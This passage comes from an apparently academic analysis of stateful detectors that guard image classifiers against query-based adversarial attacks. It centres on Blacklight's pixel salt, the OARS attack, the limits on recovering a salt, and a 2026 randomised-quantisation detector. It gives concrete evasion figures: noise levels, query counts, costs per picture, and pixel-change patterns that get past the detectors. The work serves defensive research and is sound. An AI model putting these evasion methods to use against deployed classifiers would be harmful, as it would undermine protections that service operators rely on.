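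The team first removed exact duplicates from the Flickr and video pictures. Flickr had about 1,000 duplicates per search word, or 1.3% of the pictures, so they would have caused more rejections than everything else combined. An operator could avoid rejecting duplicates by returning the earlier answer, which gives an attacker no new information.

### Attackers who try to learn the edges

One experiment compared Blacklight with and without its pixel salt. The attacker first used accept-or-reject answers to estimate q and w, then altered each query with the aim of making every window differ from those of earlier queries. A third version gave the attacker the exact values of q, w and the distance between windows, but kept the salt secret. The table gives the range of success rates for three underlying attacks, Boundary, ECO and HSJA:

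| Classifier | No pixel salt | Pixel salt | Pixel salt, settings known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GTSRB | 5% to 10% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 15% to 25% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 5% to 20% | 0% | 0% |

The first column supports the earlier suspicion that an outsider can learn a fixed quantiser from rejections alone. At least three-quarters of attempts failed even without pixel salt, so the rest of the design was already stopping most of them. All the rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests 20 attempts per combination, the number the team used in several other adaptive tests. If so, the salt reduced the total from 23 successes in 240 attempts to none. That drop is unlikely to be chance, although a zero in any single cell would be weak evidence.

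The salt had no room to improve the defence on MNIST. The three attacks were less successful there even without a detector, and most pixels were already far from a fixed bin edge because the images have black backgrounds.

With the salt on, the attacker who did not know the settings altered 5, 10 or 15 of every 20 pixel values, within the perturbation budget. Blacklight still detected 78% of the queries. The formula predicts less detection than this for large, independent changes. If five values in each window moved by 13 levels, only about 22% of the windows would stay the same after quantisation, too few for a typical match. The changes were probably smaller, or the attacker reused the same patterns across queries. An attacker who varied the changes more might have gone undetected more often.

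The attacker who knew the settings could move one value in a window by a full 50 levels, which guaranteed that the window changed despite the salt. These queries got past the detector, but the attack still failed because such large changes made the classifier's answers useless for finding the next step. Li and colleagues conclude that an attacker must choose between evading the detector and making progress.

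The size of the changes supports that explanation. The experiments measure L2 distance as an average over the picture, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 and a budget of 0.05. Moving one value in every 20 by 50 levels gives a distance of about 0.044, nearly the whole budget. There are only 40 ways to do this within a window (20 positions times two directions), and each query needed a new pattern, so after about 10,000 queries the attacker had to move four values in every 20.

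But this attacker didn't need certainty. A query escapes detection once about half its fingerprint has changed, and according to the formula, altering every value by two levels should change 56% of the windows. That adds an L2 distance of only 0.008, less than a fifth as much as this attacker used. Spreading small changes over the whole picture takes less distortion because a change's chance of crossing an edge grows in proportion to its size, while its contribution to L2 distance grows with the square of its size. The attack the team called its strongest therefore used more distortion than necessary. The OARS attack targets the tolerance instead, so it doesn't need to find the edges.

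### Noise, transformed pictures and larger steps

Li and colleagues also added untargeted random noise to the queries of five attacks on CIFAR-10, with 20 attempts per setting. Blacklight detected every attempt that would have succeeded without it. Noise with a standard deviation of 1.3 levels left the Boundary Attack with an 85% success rate and the other four with 15% or less. At 13 levels, none succeeded.

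The experiment tested noise of 1.3 and 13 levels but nothing in between, so it missed the range where the Boundary Attack might have kept working after Blacklight stopped detecting it. When two copies of a picture each carry independent noise of 1.3 levels, the formula predicts that they will share about 28 of their 50 hashes, just enough for a match. With noise of 3 levels, it predicts that they will share only about 12.

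When the attacker shifted, rotated and zoomed the queries, Blacklight again detected every attempt that would have succeeded. However, the team reported only the share of attempts detected, not how many queries Blacklight would have rejected or whether the attack would have succeeded despite the rejections.

The pixel salt makes shifted pictures harder to detect. In the unsalted version of 2020, a run of pixels gave the same hash wherever it appeared, so a picture moved sideways by one pixel kept most of its hashes. When each position has its own salt, shifted pixels get different salts and round differently. Only flat areas, where the new pixel has the same value as the old one, keep their hashes. Blacklight could still detect an attack that shifts its pictures, because shifts of up to 10% allow only 49 whole-pixel positions on a CIFAR-10 picture, and a long attack soon repeats one.

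Blacklight still detected every attempt when the attacks took larger steps. With those steps, the NES attacks stopped succeeding and HSJA's success rate fell to 15%.

Attacks with a larger perturbation budget evaded Blacklight more often. On CIFAR-10, Blacklight detected every attempt up to an average L2 budget of 0.1. At 0.15, detection fell to 75% for Boundary and 55% for HSJA, and at 0.2 it was 40% for both. Lowering the threshold from 25 matching hashes to 15 raised detection of Boundary to 95% at the largest budget, but detection of HSJA stayed at 40%, and false positives rose to 0.74%. Li argues that a budget of 0.2 is unreasonable because averaging two ordinary pictures can then count as a successful attack. The thesis shows one such example from each of the four collections, and none needs more than one query.

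### Fewer queries, or more patience

An attacker can also send fewer queries, which leaves the detector less to compare. Two hybrid attacks, which started from adversarial examples prepared on a substitute model, needed fewer than 1,500 queries on average. Blacklight detected both after two queries and caught about 99% of the remaining queries. The Blacklight paper also simulates more efficient future attacks by removing queries from recorded ones. With 50 queries left, Blacklight detected at least 89% of attempts for each of the five attacks. With 10 left, the rate ranged from 31% for label-only NES to 100% for ECO.

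Li and colleagues also considered a more extreme case, in which an attacker could infer from each answer exactly how to improve the image. One version of this attack finished in about three queries, and Blacklight detected 81% of the attempts. For attacks prepared entirely on a substitute model, they suggest pairing Blacklight with a classifier trained on adversarial examples from several models, which stopped the one such attack they tried.

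A patient attacker can wait for the store to be emptied. In this test on CIFAR-10, the attacker paused after every rejection and resumed after the next reset:

| Attack | Queries needed | Resets needed | Time with daily resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSJA | 1,121 | 1,092 | 3 years |
| Boundary | 6,160 | 2,285 | 6 years |
| NES, query-limited | 12,695 | 11,471 | 31 years |
| ECO | 16,591 | 16,590 | 45 years |
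| NES, label-only | 67,099 | 65,837 | 180 years |

HSJA got barely one useful answer per reset. The operator may well have replaced the classifier before the three years are up. But the delay applies to each picture separately, and queries based on unrelated pictures don't collide, so an attacker could work on thousands of pictures at once and finish them all in about three years. New pixel salts would not slow this attack, because it relies on the store being emptied and doesn't depend on knowing where the bin edges are.

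## How many answers it takes to recover a secret salt

To find the secret bin edges, an attacker has to learn the salt from the detector's answers, and the size of the salt sets the minimum number of answers needed. Each yes-or-no answer gives at most one bit of information about the salt, because n answers can form only 2ⁿ different sequences and so can't distinguish more than 2ⁿ possible salts.

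### The size of the secret

If an operator adds the same secret offset to every value of every picture and q = 50, only 50 offsets are distinct, because shifting the grid by a whole step puts the bin edges back where they were. If each answer rules out about half of the remaining offsets, the number of candidates falls from 50 to 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and 1. Six answers are therefore enough to recover the offset, which contains only log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 bits of information.

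Blacklight gives every position its own offset, and the bits of independent secrets add up. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so its salt holds

3,072 × log₂ 50 ≈ 17,300 bits

The same calculation gives about 4,400 bits for an MNIST digit and 850,000 bits for a 224 × 224 colour photograph. Blacklight wraps at 255, which makes all 255 salt values distinct and raises the CIFAR-10 figure to about 24,600 bits, but the lower figure is safer for a defender to use.

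Even so, 17,300 answers is not a lot. Li and colleagues allowed their attackers 100,000 queries for a single picture, and a recovered salt would work on every picture until the operator replaced it. If the salt is hard to recover, it is mostly because each real answer gives much less than one bit of information about it.

### Why a real answer carries less than one bit

An answer is worth a full bit only if the attacker has no idea which way it will go. If the rarer of the two verdicts has probability p, the answer carries at most

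H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, and this falls quickly as the verdict becomes predictable:

| Probability of the rarer verdict | Most bits per answer | Answers needed for 17,300 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 17,300 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 37,000 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 215,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 1.5 million |

The detector's verdicts on ordinary attack traffic are fairly predictable. Blacklight rejected 97% of HSJA's queries on CIFAR-10, so each answer could reveal at most 0.19 bits about the salt on average. An attacker trying to learn the salt would choose queries nearer the detector's threshold, where the verdict is less certain and an answer can reveal more.

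Even there, little of the information is about any particular edge. A pixel value that crosses an edge changes 20 of the 3,053 windows, and the fingerprint keeps only 50 hashes. About half of all single crossings leave the fingerprint unchanged. The others usually change one or two hashes, which affects the verdict only if the number of shared hashes was already right at the threshold of 25. The attacker never sees that number, and if they can estimate it only to within three or four hashes, one crossing shifts the chance of rejection by only a few percentage points. Part of each answer also reflects the hash salt, which determines which windows enter the fingerprint and carries no information about edges.

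Nor can the attacker average out the uncertainty by repeating a test, because the second copy would match the first.

All this assumes that the service returns only a verdict. If it also reported how many hashes matched, a number from 0 to 50, one answer could carry up to 5.7 bits. Response times can also leak information. In *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments*, Naor and Yogev (2014) describe work by Lipton and Naughton on hash tables, which store items in slots chosen by a hash function. Someone who timed each insertion could tell whether two items had landed in the same slot, and might eventually work out the hash function.

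### How much a partly known salt is worth

An attacker can evade Blacklight without knowing every offset, because changing about half the windows is enough. Each value belongs to 20 windows, so knowing one offset in every 40 positions would be enough. For a CIFAR-10 picture, that is 77 offsets, or about 430 bits, which looks like a serious weakness.

Knowing where the edges lie helps an attacker little, because the nearest edge is still 13 levels away on average. Moving one value in 40 across its nearest edge adds an L2 distance of about 0.009. By the earlier calculation, changing every value by two levels has the same effect with a distance of 0.008 and requires no knowledge of the salt.

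An attacker who recovered the whole salt would gain more, because they could pick the best-placed value in each run of 40, usually one or two levels from an edge. This would reduce the added distance from 0.008 to about 0.0008. Keeping the salt secret prevents this roughly tenfold reduction, which matters if the attack is already at its distortion limit, but 0.008 is well within the usual budget of 0.05.

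### What renewing the salt achieves

If the operator draws new salts at every reset, an attacker can combine only the answers from one period.

If the salt is renewed daily, an attacker on CIFAR-10 would need one perfectly informative answer every five seconds, or about 2.5 queries a second at 0.08 bits per answer. Someone with many accounts could reach either rate. The higher rate adds up to about 215,000 queries a day, which would be under 0.1% of the traffic on a service that handles 300 million images a day. For large photographs, the rate at 0.08 bits per answer rises to about 120 queries a second. These are minimum rates and exclude the work of decoding the answers.

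An operator could renew the salt more often, but each renewal also empties the store, which helps the patient attacker. If the pause-and-resume version of HSJA still needed the same number of resets but they happened hourly, it would finish in about six and a half weeks instead of three years.

The operator could reduce this trade-off by overlapping the periods, checking each query under both the old and new salts for a while. This roughly doubles the hashing and storage and gives the attacker longer to study each salt.

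### Two intrusion detectors and their secrets

No published attack appears to have recovered a pixel salt. The adaptive attackers that Li and colleagues tested tried to work around the salt without learning it, so their failure is not evidence that the salt is hard to recover. The closest evidence comes from other systems that hide a secret inside a detector.

KIDS, a keyed intrusion detection system introduced in 2010, looks for attacks in network traffic. It learns what normal traffic looks like and gives each new request an anomaly score. Both the learned model and the score depend on a secret key, which determines where the system splits a message into words. The key was meant to prevent anyone who didn't know it from designing an attack that looked normal.

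*Key-Recovery Attacks on KIDS, a Keyed Anomaly Detection System* (2015) found that recovering the key was "extremely simple" for an attacker who could send probing requests and get feedback on them. The attacks needed only a small number of queries in each of two settings. Because the score depended on the key, every response to a well-chosen request revealed information about the key.

Salted pixels share that weakness in principle, since the detector's output depends on the salt. But recovering a salt probably takes more queries than recovering a KIDS key. If the key only marks which of the 256 possible byte values separate words, it holds at most 256 bits, about a seventieth of a CIFAR-10 salt. KIDS also compares each request with a model it has already learned, so one probe need not interfere with the next, whereas it can in a stateful detector.

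A related result concerns Anagram, a detector that models normal traffic by the short runs of bytes it contains. Its designers suggested using a secret random mask to make how it processes each packet less predictable. *Randomized anagram revisited* (2014) showed that an attacker who could send chosen inputs for a short time would recover the mask, and that knowing the mask made evasion easier than it would be without randomisation. The paper also proposes a simple countermeasure.

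A leaked pixel salt could likewise leave handwritten digits less well protected than no salt would, because a random salt puts some black pixels right beside a bin edge, which a fixed grid never does. Blacklight uses windows of 50 values for MNIST, so an all-black window contains on average one pixel that a rise of a single level would push into the next bin. An attacker doesn't know which pixel that is until the salt leaks. On photographs, whose pixel values are more evenly spread, a leaked salt should give about as much protection as a fixed grid.

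### Secret offsets in watermarking

Quantisation-based watermarking uses almost the same secret to hide a message in a picture. The owner rounds values to a grid of step Δ that is shifted by a secret offset, called a dither. To limit visible damage, the owner often moves each value only part of the way to its grid point. The published values then lie in bands around the shifted grid points, and the position of the bands reveals the offset.

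Suppose an observer knows the hidden message and the bands have width W. Each published picture confines the offset at a given position to an interval of width W, and the true offset must lie where all these intervals overlap. If the values fall evenly across the band, the overlap after n pictures has an average width of

2W / (n + 1)

With Δ = 50 and values moved 80% of the way to the grid, W is 10. One picture cuts the offset's possible range from 50 levels to 10. Nine pictures cut it to 2 on average, and 19 pictures to 1. Each further halving takes about twice as many pictures, but the total is still small. Every picture gives a reading at all positions, so the same 19 pictures would roughly locate 3,072 independent offsets.

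A salted detector avoids this because it never publishes a rounded value. Its attacker gets one verdict for the whole picture, while the watermark observer gets 3,072 measurements. Independent offsets help a detector a great deal because its single verdict mixes the effects of many of them, but they do little to protect a watermark. The detector would lose this advantage if the rounded pictures leaked, for example through a debugging log. An attacker who had the original picture could then use each rounded value to narrow the salt at its position to the width of one bin, and a few more pictures would narrow it further.

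### When a short key is enough

Computer scientists have studied the general problem of secret randomness under adaptive queries, in which each query can depend on earlier answers. Naor and Yogev did so for Bloom filters, which are compact records of a set. A Bloom filter always answers "yes" for a member and wrongly answers "yes" for a small fraction ε of everything else. One of their examples is a spam filter with a list of approved senders. Spammers can write to their own accounts, see which addresses get through, and use the results to find more addresses that the filter wrongly accepts.

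In the formal version, the attacker makes t queries and must then name a new item that the filter wrongly accepts. The filter is resilient if the attacker succeeds with probability at most ε, the same error rate as for a query chosen in advance.

Naor and Yogev proved that a short key can achieve this, to within a negligible amount, against any attacker with realistic computing power. The filter first scrambles each item with a keyed function called a pseudorandom permutation. Two addresses that differ by one letter become unrelated strings, so the answers about one don't help with the other. The only extra memory needed is for the key. The method relies on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. If no such functions exist, an attacker can defeat every Bloom filter that takes substantially less memory than an exact list, including filters that use fresh randomness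 when answering.

About 128 informative answers could in principle be enough to identify a 128-bit key, but nobody can do the computation needed to find it, so the bit count badly underestimates the attacker's task in this setting. Blacklight's hash salt should be protected in the same way if it is long enough, because SHA-3 scrambles each window completely.

The pixel salt can't scramble its input, because it acts before the hash, where near-copies must remain alike for the detector to recognise them. Each offset affects one position by a simple rule, so any evidence about an offset directly narrows the range of values it could have. An operator could generate all 3,072 offsets from one 128-bit key, which would make the salt easy to renew, but an attacker could still study the offsets one at a time.

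Naor and Yogev also constructed a filter for attackers with unlimited computing power. It withstands t queries using on the order of n log(1/ε) + t bits of memory, where n is the size of the set. The extra memory grows in proportion to the number of queries, much as the counting argument for the salt would suggest.

Linear sketches, which multiply an input by a random matrix to produce a short summary, have no such fix. Naor and Yogev cite a 2013 result by Hardt and Woodruff that no linear sketch can reliably estimate the length of a vector, even roughly, after someone has tried a moderately large number of inputs chosen based on its earlier estimates. Rounding isn't linear, so the theorem doesn't cover salted pixels.

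### Evading a hash without recovering it

Blacklight is closer to locality-sensitive hashing, a standard method for finding similar items quickly. In its simplest form, this method represents each item as a string of bits, and each hash function reads a few randomly chosen positions. A query matches a stored item if the two are close enough and at least one of many such functions gives the same result for both. For a query fixed in advance, the method misses a near neighbour with only a small probability δ.

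*On the adversarial robustness of Locality-Sensitive Hashing in Hamming space* (Kapralov, Makarov and Sohler, 2024) shows that this guarantee can fail badly under adaptive queries. The attacker knows the stored items and the settings but not which positions the functions read, and looks for a query that the structure should match to a stored item but doesn't. Random guessing takes on the order of 1/δ queries. The adaptive attack takes on the order of log(cr) × log(1/δ), where cr is the largest distance at which the structure may still report a match. If δ is one in a million and cr is 1,000 bits, guessing takes about a million queries, and the adaptive attack takes about 200 times a constant.

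The attacker moves a query away from a stored item one bit at a time until the match disappears. Every hash function that still matched just before then must read the last bit changed. Changing that bit alone defeats all those functions while adding only one bit of distance. By finding a limited number of such bits, the attacker can defeat every function that matters near that item. The attacker never reconstructs the rest of the secret, so the number of bits in a secret limits how fast someone can recover it but not how fast they can bypass it.

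The proof requires suitable settings and a stored item with no close neighbours, and it can't be applied directly to Blacklight for several reasons. Blacklight declares a match only when more than 25 hashes are shared, so the change that ends a match exposes one window among many rather than the last shared hash. The attacker also can't see whether a pixel change crossed a quantisation edge. Kapralov and colleagues assume that the stored items stay fixed, whereas Blacklight adds the attacker's own probes to its store. Finally, their attacker needs to evade one stored item once, while a query-based attack needs a long series of queries that all avoid matching one another.

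A change of d levels crosses an unknown edge with probability d/q if the attacker chooses the change without information about the salt. Once the attacker uses the detector's answers to choose changes, the probability may no longer be d/q.

*On Differential Privacy for Adaptively Solving Search Problems via Sketching* (2025) offers a repair for locality-sensitive hashing. The defender keeps many independently randomised copies of the structure and protects their random choices with differential privacy, which limits what answers reveal about hidden data. For T queries, this method needs about √T copies, times a factor that depends on the stored data, whereas the obvious approach uses one copy per query. The saving holds only if the stored data meet a certain condition.

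The proof doesn't cover salted pixels, but it gives a rough idea of how much computation the defence might need. For a defence meant to withstand 100,000 queries, √T alone comes to 316 copies. The graphics-card version of Blacklight takes 20 milliseconds to check one large photograph, so running 316 copies one after another would take more than six seconds per query.

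## Attacks that learn the tolerance and ignore the salt

An attacker can stop two queries from colliding without knowing where any bin edge lies. The attacker only needs to know the detector's tolerance, which is the amount of random change that stops collisions. The tolerance is one number, whereas the salt for a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 separate offsets.

The salt does not hide the detector's tolerance. An attacker who adds a little noise to every pixel value can't tell which values will cross a quantisation edge, but the detector's verdict depends only on how many hashes still match. With thousands of independent offsets, a given amount of noise disturbs nearly the same share of windows under every salt. The tolerance is therefore predictable, even though having so many offsets makes the salt slow to recover.

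Drawing a new salt doesn't help either, because the tolerance depends on the quantisation step, the window length and the matching threshold, which all stay the same. An attacker who measured the tolerance before the salt changed can still use it afterwards.

An attacker can measure the tolerance with few queries, because the share of noisy pictures that the detector rejects shows whether the noise is above or below it. Ten such comparisons can narrow a range to about a thousandth of its original width, which amounts to about 10 bits of information, compared with 17,300 bits for the salt.

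### What OARS estimates

OARS adapts existing query-based attacks. Feng and colleagues identify three points where an attack may send queries that are too close together: when it adds noise to find a promising direction, when it takes a step in that direction, and when it closes in on the boundary between two classes. OARS uses the detector's rejections to estimate the smallest change at each point that makes collisions rare. If the detector later rejects a query, the attack replaces it with a newly drawn one. On the image datasets, the noise estimate for NES, HSJA and QEBA used 200 queries from a budget of 100,000.

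The method assumes that collisions become rarer as the noise grows. For Blacklight, this follows from the window-survival formula, in which a larger average change makes a window less likely to keep its hash. The assumption should also hold for almost any useful detector, since one that flagged heavily altered pictures more readily than lightly altered ones would miss the near-copies it is meant to catch.

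When Lee and colleagues reran OARS against Blacklight, they published the noise levels it settled on. For the Boundary Attack, the standard deviation was 4.0 pixel levels on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 on ImageNet. HSJA used evenly spread noise instead, with standard deviations that work out at 3.8 and 4.7. Two different attacks with different kinds of noise thus arrived at nearly the same number. (The formula predicts a lower tolerance on ImageNet, because of its longer windows, but the estimates don't show that.)

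These noise levels fall in the range that Blacklight's own noise experiment left untested.

### Why the noisy answers are still useful

An attack gains nothing by evading the detector if the classifier's answers no longer help its search. This happened to the noisy attacks that Li and colleagues tried, none of which succeeded with noise of 13 levels. Those attacks added the noise on top of their own changes and did not account for it, whereas OARS enlarges the noise that an attack already uses to take its measurements.

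NES shows how this works. It estimates the direction in which to change the picture as

g ≈ (1 / nσ) × Σ L(x + σuᵢ) uᵢ

where x is the current picture, each uᵢ is a random noise pattern, n is the number of patterns and σ is the strength of the noise. L is a number calculated from the classifier's scores that measures how far the picture is from the label the attacker wants. The sum weights each pattern by the result it produced. Since the attacker knows every pattern exactly, there is no unknown disturbance to remove.

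A larger σ blurs the estimate by averaging the slope over a wider neighbourhood around x. The estimate remains useful as long as the scores change in roughly the same direction across that neighbourhood.

The settings that Feng and colleagues published suggest that NES can work with a lot of blur. On CIFAR-10, they never let its noise fall below a standard deviation of 0.05, or about 13 levels. According to the window formula, two copies of a picture with independent noise of that strength would share about one window in a thousand, so collisions should have been practically impossible from the start. NES still succeeded 99% of the time. Against Blacklight, this attack probably needed only a generous guess at the tolerance, not a precise estimate.

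The perturbation budget allows such strong noise in the queries because it limits only the final picture. The final picture must also get past the detector, but this is easy. With w = 20, an average difference of about two levels from earlier queries is enough, and the usual L∞ budget allows 13.

Liu and colleagues got similar results by adding noise to their own low-query attack. The noise cut the detection rate of Blacklight, at its ImageNet settings, from about 77% of attempts to zero, and raised the attack's success rate within 100 queries from 22–24.5% to 41–43%. Any detection counted as a failure, so the attack couldn't use rejections to adjust its noise during an attempt. Six other label-only attacks, run without added noise, succeeded in 0–5% of attempts in the same test.

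### Results against four detectors

Feng and colleagues tested six attacks on 100 images each, with up to 100,000 queries per image. The perturbation budget was 0.05, measured as L∞ distance for the two attacks that use scores and as averaged L2 distance for the four that use labels. Three attacks had to produce a particular wrong label, and the other three could produce any wrong label.

The detectors were Blacklight, the 2019 account-based detector, PIHA and IIoT-SDA. PIHA hashes a smoothed version of each picture block by block. IIoT-SDA protects a malware classifier, for which the budget was 0.2. All the detectors stayed on throughout, including while OARS estimated their tolerance.

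Against Blacklight, the standard versions of all six attacks failed every time. The table gives the success rates with OARS, followed by the average number of queries in successful attempts:

| Attack | Answers used | Wrong label sought | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Faces of 307 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Scores | Particular | 99% (1,540) | 100% (10,551) | 100% (7,719) |
| Square | Scores | Any | 93% (218) | 84% (173) | 96% (211) |
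| HSJA | Labels | Particular | 82% (1,615) | 50% (27,620) | 77% (31,512) |
| QEBA | Labels | Particular | 98% (1,294) | 50% (37,924) | 93% (8,931) |
| SurFree | Labels | Any | 81% (145) | 93% (1,006) | 98% (167) |
| Boundary | Labels | Any | 98% (3,302) | 38% (4,262) | 73% (1,974) |

A repeat on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images gave 83% to 99%, so the high rates there aren't a product of the small sample.

The ImageNet results are more mixed, and Blacklight still gave some protection. In the tests by Li and colleagues, which used the same type of network and the same budget, HSJA succeeded 99% of the time against an undefended ImageNet classifier, using about 12,400 queries. With Blacklight in place, the OARS version succeeded half as often and needed more than twice as many queries. NES, by contrast, did about as well against Blacklight as against no defence. Label-only attacks probably suffer more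 when their queries have to be far apart, because a label shows only which side of a border the picture is on, while a score still shows small differences after a large change to the picture. Hiding the scores therefore makes Blacklight more effective, though SurFree's 93% success rate shows that this doesn't stop every label-only attack.

Some of the success came from replacing rejected queries, without estimating the tolerance. Feng and colleagues also ran a version that made these replacements but no estimate. On CIFAR-10, SurFree succeeded 79% of the time this way, almost as often as with full OARS. NES, HSJA and QEBA never succeeded without the estimate on any of the three image datasets, because their normal noise is so weak that nearly every replacement collides too.

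The SurFree figure seems to contradict the 0% that Li and colleagues reported for an attacker who kept going after rejections. But their attacker had to reach a particular wrong label, which is harder, and did not replace the rejected queries. The standard attacks in the OARS study were at an even greater disadvantage because they stopped at the first rejection. A 0% in either study is therefore weak evidence about how well an attacker would do by trying another query after each rejection.

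The other detectors did no better overall:

| Detector | Test | Success rates of the six attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PIHA | CIFAR-10 | 67% to 99% |
| PIHA | ImageNet | 46% to 100% |
| PIHA | Faces | 70% to 100% |
| IIoT-SDA | Malicious software | 30% to 100% |
| 2019 detector | CIFAR-10 | 98% to 100% |

For the last row, Feng and colleagues used about 50 queries to check whether the detector bans accounts, then spread ordinary attacks, without OARS, over several accounts. Square needed two accounts on average, SurFree three and HSJA 21. Standard SurFree also succeeded against IIoT-SDA 91% of the time.

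The extra queries cost little. On CIFAR-10, NES needs about 900 queries against an undefended classifier and about 1,500 against Blacklight. Commercial services typically charged $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, so the extra 600 or so cost less than a dollar. The largest extra cost was about $18 per picture, for HSJA on ImageNet.

OARS also worked on text. Blacklight had cut the success rate of TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with synonyms, from 100% to 0%. An OARS attack that measured change by the number of edits to a sentence reached a 78% success rate, but it altered 20% of the words on average, which a reader would probably notice.

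### How far the results apply to a salted detector

Feng and colleagues describe Blacklight's rounding and hashing but don't mention its pixel salt, so their tests may have used a fixed grid. This should make little difference, because a salt generally doesn't reduce the number of grid edges that random noise crosses.

The rerun by Lee and colleagues is a bigger reason for caution. They ran the OARS versions of HSJA and the Boundary Attack on 20 images from each dataset, with up to 50,000 queries per image. On ImageNet, HSJA succeeded 35% of the time and Boundary 55%, not far from the original 50% and 38%. On CIFAR-10, neither attack succeeded, whereas the original study reported 82% and 98%, a gap too large for chance to explain.

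The attacks themselves may have been weaker. Lee's team used a different CIFAR-10 classifier, and their HSJA needed 20,000 to 24,000 queries even without a defence, which leaves little room for extra queries within a limit of 50,000. In the tests by Li and colleagues, HSJA needed about 1,200 queries on CIFAR-10 and 12,400 on ImageNet. The original CIFAR-10 figures are the better guide to what a capable attacker could achieve, because they come from many more images and from six attacks with consistent results.

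### Changing the detector's settings

If an attack relies on one number, a defender might try to change the number. Feng and colleagues tested several changes to Blacklight on CIFAR-10:

| Version of the detector | OARS success | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Default (step 50, window 20) | 81% to 99% | 0.2% |
| Collision at more than 15 shared hashes instead of 25 | Above 63% for every attack | 0.9% |
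| Step 20 | 88% to 100% | 0.2% |
| Step 100 | 81% to 99% | 0.2% |
| Window 10 | 80% to 99% | 0.2% |
| Window 50 | 89% to 100% | 0.2% |
| PHash instead of Blacklight's fingerprint | 99% (NES only) | Not reported |
| PDQ instead of Blacklight's fingerprint | 96% (NES only) | Not reported |
| Blacklight and PIHA together | 63% to 95% | Not reported |

Requiring fewer shared hashes had the clearest effect, but it more than quadrupled the false alarms. The gain was small because, by the window formula, the change raises the tolerance from an average difference of about 1.7 levels to about 2.9, and the attacks can work with far more noise than that. The measured distances between attack queries confirmed that OARS moved the queries further apart as the defender raised the tolerance.

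Changing the step or the window hardly helped. If the matching threshold stayed the same, a step of 100 or a window of 10 would roughly double the tolerance, to a little over three levels. But both changes also make pictures from honest users match more often, so the team reset the threshold each time to keep false positives at 0.2%, which removed some of the gain. Small differences between these rows mean little, because QEBA's success rate against the default settings was 98% in the main experiment and 86% in this one.

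PHash and PDQ are perceptual hashes, which stay similar when someone resizes or compresses a picture. Neither protected better against NES than Blacklight's own fingerprint, even though they measure similarity very differently. OARS needs only the detector's verdicts, so it doesn't matter what the detector measures.

Combining two detectors has the same flaw. A query must get past both, but the attacker still sees one verdict and has to find one level of noise, set by whichever detector tolerates more. The combination lowered each attack's success rate by only 1 to 9 percentage points compared with PIHA alone. It must also produce at least as many false alarms as whichever detector produces more.

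These experiments suggest that no choice of settings can both stop OARS and avoid flagging honest users. To stop OARS, the tolerance has to be so large that queries different enough to escape detection no longer help the search. But it also has to be smaller than the usual difference between honest users' pictures. In the tested versions of Blacklight, false positives became a problem well before the tolerance was large enough to stop the attacks.

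### Answering with noise instead of a rejection

A defender could also try to hide collisions from the attacker by returning a random label or distorted scores instead of rejecting the query. Feng and colleagues discuss this idea but do not test it.

One objection to returning random labels is that an attacker could still tell them from real ones by studying how the answers are distributed. A classifier gives the same label to the same picture and usually to its close neighbours, while random labels vary. A second objection is that an attacker could get a misclassified input without changing any pixels. If they send the same picture twice, the second copy collides with the first and receives a random label, which is probably wrong.

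For exact duplicates, the service can easily address the second objection by repeating its earlier answer. That doesn't help honest users who submit near-duplicates, such as successive frames of a video. If the service rejects their query, they at least know something went wrong, but they could mistake a random label for a real one. Li and colleagues also considered misleading answers but chose rejection, partly because misleading answers take more computation and record-keeping.

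### An evasion that works with the salt on

Lee and colleagues tested a different way around Blacklight with the pixel salt switched on. The attack relies on knowing the quantisation step and the window length, which they say an attacker can estimate by trial and error. Like the best-informed attacker in Blacklight's own tests, theirs changes one pixel value in each window-length stretch by a whole quantisation step. This changes the rounded result despite the salt. Changing the value by half a step still worked about 65% of the time.

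Combined with the Boundary Attack, this produced an adversarial example that got past Blacklight at its recommended settings, with distortion the team describes as small. The combined attack did not need the many probing queries that OARS uses to estimate the tolerance.

The result seems to contradict the test by Li and colleagues. Full-step changes also escaped detection in that test, but the search always failed, "regardless of the perturbation budget".

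The two attackers had different goals. Li's attacker tried to make every window differ from the same window in all earlier queries, so it needed more changes as the queries accumulated. With windows of 20 values, the averaged L2 distance would have reached about 0.088 after about 10,000 queries, well over the usual budget of 0.05.

Lee's attacker chose the positions and directions at random and accepted some repeats. Two copies of the same picture altered in this way would share only about 5% of their windows, while a collision requires more than half of the fingerprint to match. One move per 20 values is therefore enough no matter how many queries the attacker has sent, and the distance stays at about 0.044. On ImageNet, where the window is 50 values long, the distance is about 0.028.

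Li's team also provides much more evidence. They tried three attacks on four image datasets and measured success within a fixed budget. Lee and colleagues show a single image and report no success rate, query count or measured distance. That example shows that a search can work despite full-step changes, but not how often it does.

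## Adding random rounding to the salt: the 2026 detector of Lee, Fang and Chang

Lee and colleagues designed their own detector to withstand both OARS and the evasion they had used on Blacklight. Like Blacklight, it rounds pixel values, groups them into windows and compares these with windows from earlier queries. The rounding, which they call salted randomised quantisation, combines a fixed salt with a random adjustment redrawn for every query. When the detector finds a run of similar pictures, it tests whether the classifier's scores for them change over time as they would during an attack.

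### The rounding rule

The paper prints the rounded result for a pixel value xᵢ as

⌊(xᵢ + s) mod N/q⌋ + Bᵢ

where N is the top of the pixel range, q is the quantisation step and s is the salt. Taken literally, "mod N/q" would wrap the values every three levels or so and scramble the picture. The authors presumably mean the same order as in Blacklight, which wraps at N and then divides by q.

Bᵢ is the new ingredient. It is either 0 or 1, and the detector draws it afresh for every pixel value of every query, with

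P(Bᵢ = 1) = (1/w) × (xᵢ mod q)/q

where w is the window length. Take a pixel of value 120, with q = 80 and w = 20. It lies halfway through the bin that runs from 80 to 159, so the fraction is 0.5, and dividing by 20 gives 2.5%. The pixel therefore becomes 1 in 39 queries out of 40 and 2 in the other one. A pixel of value 80 never moves up, and a pixel of value 159 does so almost 5% of the time.

Ordinary random rounding would use the whole fraction, so a pixel of value 120 would round up half the time. Two copies of the same picture would then share only about one window in 3,000, and the detector could not recognise anything. Dividing the fraction by w means that only about one pixel is rounded up for every two windows, whatever the window length.

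### A salt too small to move an edge

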